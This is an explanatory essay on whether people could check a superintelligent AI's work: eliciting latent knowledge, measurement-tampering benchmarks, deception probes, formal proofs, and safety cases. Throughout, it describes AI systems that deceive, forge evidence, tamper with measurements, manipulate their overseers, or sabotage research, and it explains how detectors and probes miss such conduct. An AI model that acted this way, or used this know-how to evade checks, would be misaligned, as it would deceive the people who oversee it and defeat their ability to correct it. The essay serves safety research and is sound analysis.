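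The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a far more thorough observer. It catches every trick in training because it considers all hundred weaknesses a person could have thought of, but it misses tampering that exploits physics no person understands. People could use AI assistants to learn more physics and invent harder tricks, but an AI trained to predict footage might learn much faster than people could through any kind of research. Similarly, if checkers trained a reporter by hiding prisons in simulated towns, it might learn to find only prisons that a person could have hidden.

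Another method penalises reporters that rely on the later stages of the predicting model's computation. Suppose the model works out whether the robber takes the diamond before it works out what the footage will look like. The direct translator can answer from the first result, but the human simulator needs the predicted footage, so the penalty should favour the direct translator.

This fails if the robber is careful. He first tampers with the camera so that nobody could detect a theft, then takes the diamond. Once he has tampered, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe remains unsettled. A bad reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can infer either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. A builder that ran the schools would be like this robber, because it could determine what people would believe about their lives long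 before it determined how they would live.

Christiano and colleagues found counterexamples to all the methods they considered, but a counterexample shows only that a method *could* fail. They deliberately looked for the worst case because they feared that a method that worked on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards. They thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones truthfully. In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that the problem has a solution even in the worst case.

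### Judging the future one day at a time

A truthful reporter might still be unable to tell people whether a distant future is good, because understanding it may take ideas that nobody has had yet. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a person instead ask simple questions about several possible versions of herself tomorrow, such as whether they have eaten and whether anyone has hurt them. She then picks the version she would most trust to make decisions for her. That version chooses among possible versions of herself on the following day, and so on.

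After many steps, the chain should reach somebody wise enough to judge the far future, and the AI chooses its actions by predicting what that person would think of them. It doesn't have to predict her views in detail, because people can work out for themselves what they want if the AI keeps them safe and gathers resources they can use later.

The proposal assumes that the AI can keep people safe and reasonably happy while it competes for resources, that people are willing to have the AI wait while they decide what is good, and that both the people and the AI can reason sensibly about the arrangement.

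Small errors could add up as well. If each day's choice had a one-in-100,000 chance of sending the chain somewhere bad, the chance of this happening within a century (about 36,500 days) would be about 31%. Christiano and colleagues accept this kind of risk and point out that it exists without AI too, since people's choices today always affect who they will be tomorrow. That is reasonable, but most people don't live alongside a superintelligence that can influence those choices.

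Christiano and colleagues illustrate this danger with a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, a woman decides to devote her life to making paperclips. She is happy with her decision and sees nothing wrong in how she reached it. A reporter that answers only simple factual questions might not reveal anything wrong either. They suggest comparing her with versions of herself who watched other advertisements. If almost none of them care about paperclips, this advertisement probably manipulated her.

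But sometimes the unusual version is the sensible one. If most mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, the woman who breathed ordinary air and stayed sane would be the unusual case. The paper therefore also proposes favouring conditions like those people are used to, and it describes the whole approach as unfinished.

It is better suited to judging a plan than a finished world. With a plan, the first person in the chain grew up before the builder took over, but in a finished world the builder may have been influencing that person since birth.

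### Detecting tampered measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the vault into an experiment by generating thousands of short computer programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault that contains a diamond. Three measurements then test whether anything in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether anything is as hard as one, and whether the printed list of contents includes one. In one program, the protector changes the code behind two of the measurements and adds a hard rock, so all three measurements still indicate that the diamond is there after the robber takes it.

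The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to get it to tell real diamonds from fake results. They had reliable answers only for simple programs without successful tampering. They scored each method by how often it ranked a real success above a fake one, so guessing would score 50%.

Another of their four datasets is closer to the checkers' situation. It consists of stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI that has to make a certain profit. An auditor checks the profit by looking at the bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing the transactions. In some stories the AI plans to earn the money, and in others it plans to forge the evidence. When Roger and colleagues trained a detector on only the easy stories, it did worse than guessing, because it tended to rank forgeries above real profits. The experiment used a small language model, but it shows that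 a detector trained on easy cases may not work on hard ones.

The best method for these stories looked for traces of tampering. If the website shows the money but the bank says on the phone that there isn't any, somebody may have tampered with one measurement and failed to tamper with the other. The method used such cases to train a *probe*, a simple formula that produces a score from the numbers inside a model. The probe did better than the simpler methods but was far from perfect. On a dataset of faulty programs that pass their tests, no method came close to a detector trained on the right answers.

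This kind of probe is trained on tampering that partly failed, and a superintelligent builder might never fail in a way anyone noticed. The tampering also came from the researchers or from GPT-4's stories, not from an AI that had learned to win approval by tampering.

### Reading an AI's internals

More recent probes have done well on larger models. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested probes on Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B in situations where it behaved deceptively, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety tests. When they set the probe to flag 1% of ordinary conversations by mistake, it caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers. They still didn't think this was good enough to be a reliable defence.

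Suppose the checkers think there is a 10% chance that the builder's answer about prisoners is a lie, and a probe with these error rates doesn't flag it. The chance of a lie then falls to between 0.1% and 0.6%. That is much lower, but still at least a thousand times too high for checkers who can tolerate only a one-in-a-million risk. They could lower it further by asking many questions, but only if the probe didn't miss every lie about the prison for the same reason.

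Other tests have been less encouraging. *Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, collects more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from four models. The detectors they tried consistently missed certain kinds of lie, especially those that nobody could recognise from the conversation alone, which are the ones checkers would most need help with.

A probe for deception also depends on the AI treating what it does as deception. If the builder left the prisoners out of its report because it thought ten thousand people in ten billion didn't matter, its internals might show no sign of dishonesty. To find the omission, the checkers would need a way to read the information the builder has about prisoners, whether or not it is trying to hide anything. This would be even harder if its reasoning were no longer in a form people could read.

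### When is a summary complete enough?

The checkers can rely on a summary only if its sentences are true as readers will understand them. For example, the AI writing the summary must not exclude prisoners from "residents" without saying so. It also needs information the builder hasn't altered, since an honest summary of false records would still be wrong.

The summary must also lead to the right verdict. Let *F* be the full truth about the world, *S* the summary, and *V* the verdict that a checker would reach after reading and understanding either of them. The summary is complete enough for that checker if

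$$V(S)=V(F).$$

Nobody can read *F*, so the checkers can't test this directly. A critic can challenge the summary by adding a true fact, such as that ten thousand people live in locked rooms under the sea. But this fact could be misleading too. If these people were volunteers on a two-week research trip and could leave at any time, the original verdict might have been right. The checkers would have to hear the builder's reply, and then perhaps the critic's reply to that, so they would be back to judging a debate.

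Christiano and colleagues aim only for truthful answers to simple factual questions, and they accept that important things may be happening that people have no way to ask about. That might be enough to keep people safe while they learn more, but not for somebody who has to give a final verdict on a world this year.

Which facts matter also depends on who is reading. One checker would reject the world if she knew about the drug at the festival, while another would like it. To write a complete summary for each of them, the AI would have to predict which facts would change that person's mind. It could use the same predictions to decide what to leave out.

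## Can a good world be defined well enough to be proved?

Unlike a summary, a formal proof can't leave out a step, because a computer program checks it line by line and rejects it if anything is missing. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, so the checkers would like the AI to prove that its world is good. But someone first has to write down the exact statement to be proved.

### A model, a specification and a proof

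Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems that come with proofs of this kind. Their proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A *specification* is a precise written condition that those effects have to meet.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes, or at least a reliable upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

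For example, the builder might plan a power supply for a neighbourhood of 10,300 people. In the model, each person can use anything from 0 to 5 kilowatts at any moment, and the specification requires supply to cover demand at all times. Total demand can therefore never exceed 51.5 megawatts, so a supply that never falls below 52 megawatts meets the specification. The proof covers both a quiet night and an evening when every oven is on, so nobody has to predict which will happen.

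Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both very accurate and easy to understand. They suggest that the model could instead allow each person a range of behaviour, and the verifier could prove that the specification holds for the whole range.

They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while the roads stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Bridges are a more hopeful example. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

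Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on eight levels by how much safety they would provide. The second-lowest level relies on a panel of people to judge whether a system seems safe. The highest level is a specification that captures everything people might want in every situation, which nobody knows how to write.

### What a valid proof settles

The program that checks a proof can be as short as a few hundred lines of human-written code, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, so the thousand checkers could read all of it or write their own. The proof can be very long. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers if *n* is greater than 2. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the proof is about 13 million lines of code. At five seconds a line,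 one person working 2,000 hours a year would need nine years to read it. If a program checks the proof, that person only has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses.

For a world, the theorem would have the form

$$M\models\varphi,$$

which means that the specification φ holds in every course of events that the world model *M* allows. For this one statement, the gap in computing power between the builder and the checkers no longer matters. However clever the builder is, it can't get a false proof past a correct checking program running on a sound computer.

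But the theorem says nothing about whether the real world behaves as *M* allows, or whether every world that meets φ is good. Let *a* be the chance that the real world does something *M* doesn't allow, *b* the chance that the world is bad even though it meets φ, and *c* the chance that the program accepts a false proof. Then

$$\Pr(\text{the proof passes and the world is bad})\le a+b+c.$$

If *c* is one in a billion, *a* is 1% and *b* is 5%, the limit is just over 6%, and a perfect checking program would barely change it.

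A bad model can even make the proof worthless. Suppose *M* assumes that a building with people in it has no doors, and also that they all leave by the door every evening. These assumptions contradict each other, so *M* allows no course of events. Every specification then holds in *M*, including "nobody is suffering". The checkers can catch this by asking for one example of a course of events that *M* allows. A model that is consistent and realistic but leaves out the sealed facility under the sea is much harder to catch.

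### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme that takes this approach, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

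The programme changed direction because AI advanced faster than its directors had expected. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to general tools for modelling and proof, and it is applying these tools to cybersecurity first. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple has stayed on as an adviser. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

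This work is useful, but proving that a phone's software is secure doesn't show that we can prove anything about a whole world. Ammann points out that as proofs become easier to produce, people's trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to understand and audit these carefully. A builder could also prove a theorem about one world and build a different one, so, as Ammann notes, anyone who relies on somebody else's proof needs a good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them.

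### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics should be the easiest test of this approach, because mathematicians largely agree on their definitions and a theorem about prime numbers doesn't need a model of human behaviour. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written largely by an AI model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine says about a third did. OpenAI acknowledged that the results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

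Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's news roundup *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in its own audit.

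Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version, which were more than half. These will be slow for people to check by reading. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor.

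An error in one manuscript can also affect others that rely on it. One manuscript contains a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and neither had been confirmed by 10 October, when Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed the release in *On mass-produced math* (2026).

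A Lean proof rules out errors in the reasoning, but it can still prove the wrong statement. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Sometimes this is easy to check. One 199-page manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are spread out, is never zero at any point with a real part above 7/8. The formal statement takes only nine lines and uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. A mathematician can therefore check what the proof establishes without reading the whole manuscript.

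The checkers would want a nine-line definition of a good world, but it would need words such as "free" and "flourishing", and no library contains an accepted formal definition of either.

### When the explanation doesn't match the proof

A valid proof may also fail to support the explanation that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a simple theorem:

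$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0\quad\text{for every } x\ge -1.$$

They gave a chatbot a wrong proof, which claimed that *p*(*x*) equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When *x* is 0, the first expression gives −1 and the second gives 1. They asked the chatbot to translate the wrong proof into Lean, and it returned a valid proof that corrected the mistake. Someone who took Lean's acceptance of this proof as confirmation of the original argument would have been mistaken.

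They found similar mismatches outside the 722 manuscripts, in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean version needs five, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

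A builder would probably give the checkers a formal proof and an explanation they could read. A program would check the proof, and the checkers would learn from the explanation why, for example, nobody goes hungry when a harvest fails. If the explanation doesn't match the proof, the world may still meet the specification, but the checkers will be wrong about what keeps people fed. They might later close a grain store that the proof depends on.

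Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can always translate mathematical writing faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is in general even harder than the halting problem. Many cases are still easy, as with the halting problem, and AI systems are quickly getting better at translation. In May 2026 Meta published formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks that were full of errors. By November Anthropic said it could do in 30 hours what had taken 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom Math, a startup, formalised a classification theorem whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages, and said it had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. A superintelligent builder would probably have little trouble writing proofs, so the checkers would spend most of their year on the model and the specification.

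### Proving a minimum

The checkers could ask for much less than a complete definition of a good world. In the open agency architecture, an earlier version of Dalrymple's proposal, the aim is to find a formal condition that limits some of the worst outcomes and guarantees everybody a minimum of good ones, such as access to enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. A world that fails this conservative condition may still be good, but one that meets it should at least avoid the disasters it covers.

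Supporters of formally defining a good world point out that people's informal judgments of outcomes are inconsistent, and that written laws have helped reduce serious wrongs by drawing clear lines. They also hope that the right concepts have surprisingly short formal definitions, which people could review as programmers review code, perhaps with help from AI.

Like Armstrong's satisficing, a minimum also gives the AI less reason than a score would to look for strange worlds. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a specification can be satisfied completely, so that the AI has no reason to keep pushing for more.

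Here is a first attempt at the condition. Let *r_i*(*t*) be the resources that person *i* can use at time *t*, with *t* = 0 as the present, and let *T* be the length of the guarantee. The builder has to prove that

$$\Pr\bigl(r_i(t)\ge r_i(0)\ \text{for every person } i \text{ and every time } t\le T\bigr)\ge 1-\delta.$$

This condition leaves a lot undecided, although it looks precise. If it applies to people only while they are alive, the builder can meet it by killing everyone. If it still applies after they die, one natural death breaks it. Children born later have no previous standard of living. If *r* measures money, the builder can meet the condition by keeping everyone's income the same while rents rise tenfold. If it measures possessions, a pianist who loses the use of her hands counts as well off as before, because she still has her piano. A man with five servants can keep his standard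 of living only if five people go on serving him, though they may now prefer to do something else. The condition also allows people who are starving today to go on starving.

We could fix each of these problems, and the condition would be longer and better. But this was only one condition, and we found the fixes by thinking of ways to cheat, of which a superintelligent builder could find many more.

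Wentworth made a similar point about software. If he paid a contractor to write part of an app, he could in principle use formal verification to check that the code does what he wants. But stating what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code. Even then, he would expect a security expert to be very suspicious of the verifier's assumptions.

This isn't true of every task. The rules of sudoku are much shorter than a search for the solution, and the statement about the zeta function was much shorter than its proof. But people already had exact definitions of all the terms in both cases. For a world, they would also have to write the definitions, which could easily take longer than the year they have. The minimum is still worth having if they finish it, because a world proved to have no famine is better than one that only seems to have none.

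### If the model is wrong

We may learn nothing about the real world from a proof about the wrong model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physics alone. Attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out.

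Dalrymple and colleagues have three answers to this objection. First, the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong in each of *n* steps, and the proof covers all of them, the specification will hold in the real world with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With a 1% chance of error per year, the formula guarantees only a 37% probability over a century. Reaching 99% over a thousand years would require a chance of error of no more than about one in 100,000 per year. The formula shows how accurate the model needs to be, but the checkers still need a value for ε, and if they get it from the builder, they are trusting the builder again.

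Their second answer is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires that accurate models of the world be possible. This seems right, but it shows only that the builder can have an accurate model, not that the people checking its work can. The people judging the SmartVault's footage had the same difficulty.

Finally, they point out that every way of making AI safe relies on some assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a proof to an unexplained assurance. The checkers can divide up the assumptions and test some of them, though they can't easily test for something the model leaves out.

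Proofs about individual devices may help more. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably will not make certain pathogens, and sensors that erase their secret keys when they detect tampering. If people built such sensors before the builder took over, the checkers would have some measurements that the builder would find hard to forge. People could also build a machine to choose the checkers' random samples.

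### A society with nobody in it

No list of resources guarantees that anyone exists to enjoy them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines "a Disneyland without children", a technologically advanced society that is richer and more complex than any on Earth today but in which nobody is conscious.

A society whose inhabitants weren't conscious could pass almost any inspection. They might still say that they love their families, laugh at jokes and complain about the weather. If consciousness matters, the checkers' report would be missing the most important fact about the world, and visiting wouldn't reveal it. The checkers could add "the inhabitants are conscious" to the specification, but a proof would need a formal definition of consciousness, and scientists don't agree on one. An AI could learn the concept from examples instead, but nobody can label the difficult examples correctly.

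Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, take the most developed approach to this problem. They derive 14 *indicators* of consciousness from scientific theories about how a conscious system processes information. According to global workspace theory, for example, a conscious system has many specialised processes that compete for a limited space, and whatever enters that space becomes available to all of them. An AI that works this way has several of the indicators. The more indicators a system has, the stronger a candidate it is for consciousness. They judged that no AI at the time was a strong candidate, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one.

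The method assumes that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Many philosophers and scientists accept this as a working assumption, but others think that consciousness needs a living body or a particular kind of matter. If the second group is right, a computer could have all 14 indicators and not be conscious.

An AI can also imitate the signs people look for. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the *gaming problem*. A language model has learned from human writing about pain, joy and fear, so it can describe these feelings convincingly whether or not it has them. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner therefore suggest testing an AI before it has learned what people say about consciousness, to see whether it comes up with ideas such as surviving the death of its body. This might work for an AI whose training people control, but not for inhabitants designed by a superintelligent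 builder that knew about the test.

Butlin and colleagues partly avoid the problem by looking at how a system works instead of what it says. But a builder that has read their list of signs of consciousness can add one, such as a global workspace, as easily as it can control what the system says. Suppose a sign appears in 90% of conscious systems and 20% of unconscious ones. If the checkers start with a 50% chance that the inhabitants are conscious, seeing the sign raises this to 82%. But if the builder gives the sign to every system it makes, conscious or not, the chance stays at 50%.

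The checkers could require the inhabitants to be ordinary biological humans. They would then have as much reason to believe the inhabitants are conscious as they have to believe it of their own neighbours. This is probably the best safeguard against Bostrom's empty society, but it would exclude digital people even if they were conscious and living wonderful lives. The requirement also becomes hard to apply if people gradually replace parts of their brains with machines. Someone who had replaced her whole brain might report that nothing had changed, but this wouldn't prove she was still conscious, because a machine that imitated her perfectly would say the same.

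The opposite mistake, leaving out beings that are conscious, is just as serious. A world of ten billion contented humans might depend on a trillion digital workers. If these workers have a 1% chance of being conscious, the expected number of conscious workers is ten billion, the same as the number of humans. A report that gave only the humans' opinions of their lives could miss most of the suffering in the world.

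### One moral mistake

Bostrom's society has everything except the one thing that gives the rest its value. In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that a milder version of this problem is common. A future could be rich, free and peaceful but still lose most of its potential value through one moral mistake. For example, people might treat digital minds as property even though they have feelings. Farming is a present-day example. If the suffering of farmed animals matters as much as some people think, it may cancel out much of the good that has come from people growing richer.

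One way to understand the argument is to treat value as a product of several factors, such as how well people live, how many minds there are, and how fairly they treat one another. Suppose there are ten factors, each between 0 and 1. If nine are 1 and the other is 0.1, the world has 10% of its possible value. If each factor is a random number between 0 and 1, about one future in 270 million has at least half of the possible value.

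This result comes mostly from multiplying the ten factors. If we average them instead, a world with nine perfect factors and one of 0.1 scores 0.91, and half of the random futures score above 0.5. Some kinds of value probably multiply. Nobody benefits from a long life if she isn't conscious, so a zero for consciousness should bring the total to zero. But beautiful music and good food seem more like separate benefits, and a world with terrible food could still have most of what makes life good.

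People could also object that value has diminishing returns. If ten billion flourishing lives provide most of the value that a future can have, wasting every other galaxy is a small loss. This makes an excellent future much easier to reach, but only if bad things have diminishing returns too. Suppose all the good in a world is worth at most 100 points, and each atrocity subtracts 1 point however many there are. A huge civilisation with 150 atrocities then scores no better than −50, even if the atrocities affect a tiny part of it.

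A more practical reply is that people can correct their moral mistakes. If they stay free to argue and experiment, they may eventually notice that digital workers have feelings and stop mistreating them. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this in a companion essay and doubt that people will converge on the right values by themselves. They put more hope in bargains between people with different values. Either way, the checkers have a good reason to reject any world where people can't correct their moral mistakes.

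The standard may also be too demanding for judging whether a world is good. A world with 1% of the greatest possible value could still contain ten billion wonderful lives, and it would be odd to call it bad. The checkers should surely let these people go on living as they do. But if they are deciding whether to lock this world in forever, they should also count the other 99% of possible value, which nobody could ever recover.

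### Three worlds that could each be good

Thoughtful people may disagree about which world is best, even if they agree on all the facts and nobody has made an obvious mistake. Here are three worlds that could all meet the minimum:

- In the calm world, ten billion people live without grief or serious conflict, because the builder has removed their capacity for both.
- In the free world, ten billion people still grieve, quarrel and sometimes ruin their lives.
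- In the crowded world, a hundred billion people live decent lives that are less comfortable than those in the other two.

A builder could call any of these benevolent and defend its choice with respectable moral philosophy. The checkers might try to settle the matter by voting. Suppose they split into three equal groups with these preferences:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
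|---|---|---|---|
| A | Calm | Free | Crowded |
| B | Free | Crowded | Calm |
| C | Crowded | Calm | Free |

Suppose two thirds of the checkers prefer the calm world to the free one, two thirds prefer the free world to the crowded one, and two thirds prefer the crowded world to the calm one. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet discovered that majority preferences can form a cycle like this. If the checkers first vote between calm and free, and then between the winner and crowded, crowded wins. If they start with free against crowded, calm wins, and if they start with crowded against calm, free wins. A builder that chooses the order of the votes can therefore choose which world wins, without lying to anyone or changing anyone's preferences.

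One person can have preferences that go in a circle too. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking can satisfy all three preferences, but others can still help them by letting them choose their own topping and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would treat humanity much the same way. It would act on wishes that nearly everyone would share after learning and thinking more, such as not wanting to die, and would leave people's other choices to them.

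This is a sensible way to handle pizza, but it is harder to apply to the three worlds. Each community could choose its own way of life, but then children in the calm communities would lose the capacity for grief before they were old enough to choose. Either allowing parents to make that choice for them or forbidding it would mean taking a side in the argument.

People might find it easier to agree on a method than on an answer. Arbital gives the analogy of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron by a factor of a million. Neither would accept the other's figure or a compromise, but both would accept an experiment. An experiment can show at least one of the scientists that he is wrong, but it isn't clear what could show this to someone who prefers the free world to the calm one.

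A method for reaching agreement can also go badly wrong. In one proposal, people bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, one of them at random becomes dictator. A note on Arbital describes what could happen if 1% of people truly wanted to create a hell for everyone else. Suppose hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If bargaining fails, everyone else can expect

$$0.99\times 1-0.01\times 100=-0.01,$$

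which is worse than nothing. They would therefore do better to give the 1% almost everything in exchange for a promise not to create hell. The checkers could confirm that the builder had followed the agreed procedure perfectly and still end up with a terrible result.

### People who want what they have

A builder can make people content either by giving them more of what they want or by getting them to want less. If 97% of the people in a world truthfully say they are content, an outsider would need a good reason to doubt that the world is good, but their answers don't show which method the builder used.

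People sometimes change what they want to fit what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster calls the results *adaptive preferences*, and his example is the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cites a survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine began there. Many widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but very few widows did, though widows there had worse lives and probably worse health. The widows may have learned to expect little.

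A builder could do this on a much larger scale. Suppose it raises children who never want to leave their neighbourhood, ask who is in charge, or learn anything difficult. As adults they have everything they want. A perfect lie detector would find nothing wrong, because they aren't lying to visitors or hiding any fear. They would vote to keep the builder, and the minimum doesn't rule this world out, because they have more resources than their grandparents did.

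The checkers could ask what these people would think after another thousand years of reflection. But Arbital points out that the AI would influence those years too. Leaving the AI out of the prediction may not help, because people might accidentally alter their own brains until anything made them blissfully happy.

It is hard to write a specification that forbids this kind of influence. A rule that the builder must not change what people want would forbid it to run a school, recommend a book or cure somebody's depression. A rule that it may change what people want only if they approve has to specify when they approve. A builder that can change somebody's wishes can usually change her opinion of the change too, so her approval afterwards is weak evidence. Her approval beforehand is better evidence, but a newborn child can't give it. If the builder asks the child's great-grandparents instead,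 they may reject changes that are improvements.

The checkers could ask the builder to leave one region alone, apart from providing food and medicine. People who grew up there could then live in the builder's world for a while and say which they preferred. John Stuart Mill thought that the best judge of two pleasures was somebody who had experienced both, and these judges would also have had childhoods that the builder hadn't designed. If nearly all of them wanted to go home, the checkers would have learned something important. It would be harder to know what to conclude if nearly all of them wanted to stay, because the builder would have had time to influence them while they lived there.

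## Can confidence in the AI replace checking the outcome?

The checkers could certify one AI and the way it reasons, then believe its report on the world it built, instead of inspecting ten billion lives. A heart surgery patient relies on her surgeon in the same way. She accepts his word that the operation went well, without watching it and judging each cut, because a medical school trained him, examiners tested him, and the hospital has records of how many of his patients survived.

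Relying on confidence in the AI would save a lot of work. It would also help with facts that a visit can't settle, such as whether a woman who seems cheerful is frightened, because an honest AI that knew the answer would tell the people checking. It would help less with whether the world is good, since an honest AI could still have different values from the people it reports to.

But the surgeon's certificate comes from other surgeons, who were able to judge him, and anyone can count his patients' deaths. If he has performed 500 operations without a death, we can be 95% confident that he loses fewer than 0.6% of his patients. To show with the same confidence that the risk is below one in a million, he would need about 3 million operations without a death. The builder has no examiners who understand its work as well as it does, and it has probably never built a world before.

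### Seeing that it works better than you do

Yudkowsky's rule was to trust nothing until he saw that it worked better than he did. A weaker party can see this when results are easy to check. Someone who doesn't understand a chess program's moves can still count its wins. People checking the AI's work could ask it to factor large numbers or predict next month's weather. Success would show that it is good at those tasks, but would give them much less reason to believe it when it says that nobody is suffering in secret.

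Outperforming people is also a low standard for tasks that people do badly. If people correctly judge a predicted future half the time and the AI does so 90% of the time, the AI is clearly better, but it still has a one-in-ten chance of misjudging the only world we have.

Yudkowsky adds that parts people trust separately may not be trustworthy together. Suppose one system forecasts harvests and another decides how much farmers should plant, and both do well in separate tests. When they are connected, a forecast of a good harvest leads the second system to cut planting, which makes the forecast wrong.

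### When an AI's word deserves belief

In *Legitimate Deliberation*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski asks what could make people trust an AI's word for good reasons, and not just because it is superhumanly persuasive. He starts with *endorsement*. A checker endorses the builder's opinion on a question if she expects that she would adopt it once she learned it. If $P_C$ is her probability for a claim *x* and $P_B$ is the builder's, this means roughly that

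$$P_C(x\mid P_B(x)=p)=p.$$

For example, someone might think there is a 10% chance of a hidden prison, but would lower this to 0.1% if she learned that the builder's own estimate was 0.1%. She can endorse the builder's opinions on some questions but not others. People don't endorse even all of their own future opinions, because they might form them after forgetting something relevant or while drunk.

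An AI that tried to maximise endorsement would probably exploit flaws in how people decide whom to believe, much as a marketing world exploits those of its inspectors. Demski therefore uses *legitimacy* for the kind of reasoning that people *should* endorse. He lists dozens of possible signs of legitimacy, including few assumptions, agreement between several independent lines of reasoning, a method that has rarely misled people in cases they could check, a reasoner who wasn't aiming for a particular conclusion, and no equally good argument for the opposite conclusion.

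A checker can count the assumptions in an argument, but it is much harder to tell whether a superintelligence was aiming for a particular conclusion, or whether there is an equally good opposing argument she hasn't heard. Those last two things would best distinguish a sound argument from one that is only persuasive.

Demski also considers how an AI should treat feedback from people. Suppose an AI already accepts whatever its trainers will later teach it. If it can predict that on Wednesday they will wish it had shut down on Tuesday, it shuts down on Tuesday. But if it can also manipulate them into approving of manipulation, it may treat their future approval as a reason to manipulate them. He wants the AI to give no weight to feedback that it gets by manipulating people or taking over the feedback system. An AI that followed this rule wouldn't cite the approval of people raised in its own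 schools as evidence that the world it built is good.

Demski doubts that legitimacy has a short definition, so people and AIs would have to improve their understanding of it together. He hopes that a roughly legitimate AI would help its trainers correct its remaining faults. If each round of correction left 80% of the faults, ten rounds would reduce them to 11% of what they were, but if each round increased them by 10%, they would grow to 2.6 times their original size. Demski hasn't shown that the faults would shrink, and he warns that ruling out most but not all kinds of manipulation could easily be catastrophic. One commenter pointed out that people have conflicting ideas of good reasoning, so applying each idea to itself could lead to very different results.

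### The premises of a safety case

A *safety case* is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. Its premises are explicit, so a critic can look for the weakest one.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out such an argument for an AI that does research inside an AI company. They assume it is better than people, but not extremely so. It works in a data centre with no outside connection for, say, twelve hours, and does one to two weeks of human work in that time. It then hands over something like a research paper, and its developers reset the data centre. They have to show that it won't sabotage the research, and the argument rests on four claims:

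1. Training has taught the AI to debate about as well as it can.
2. An AI that debates this well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of mistakes.
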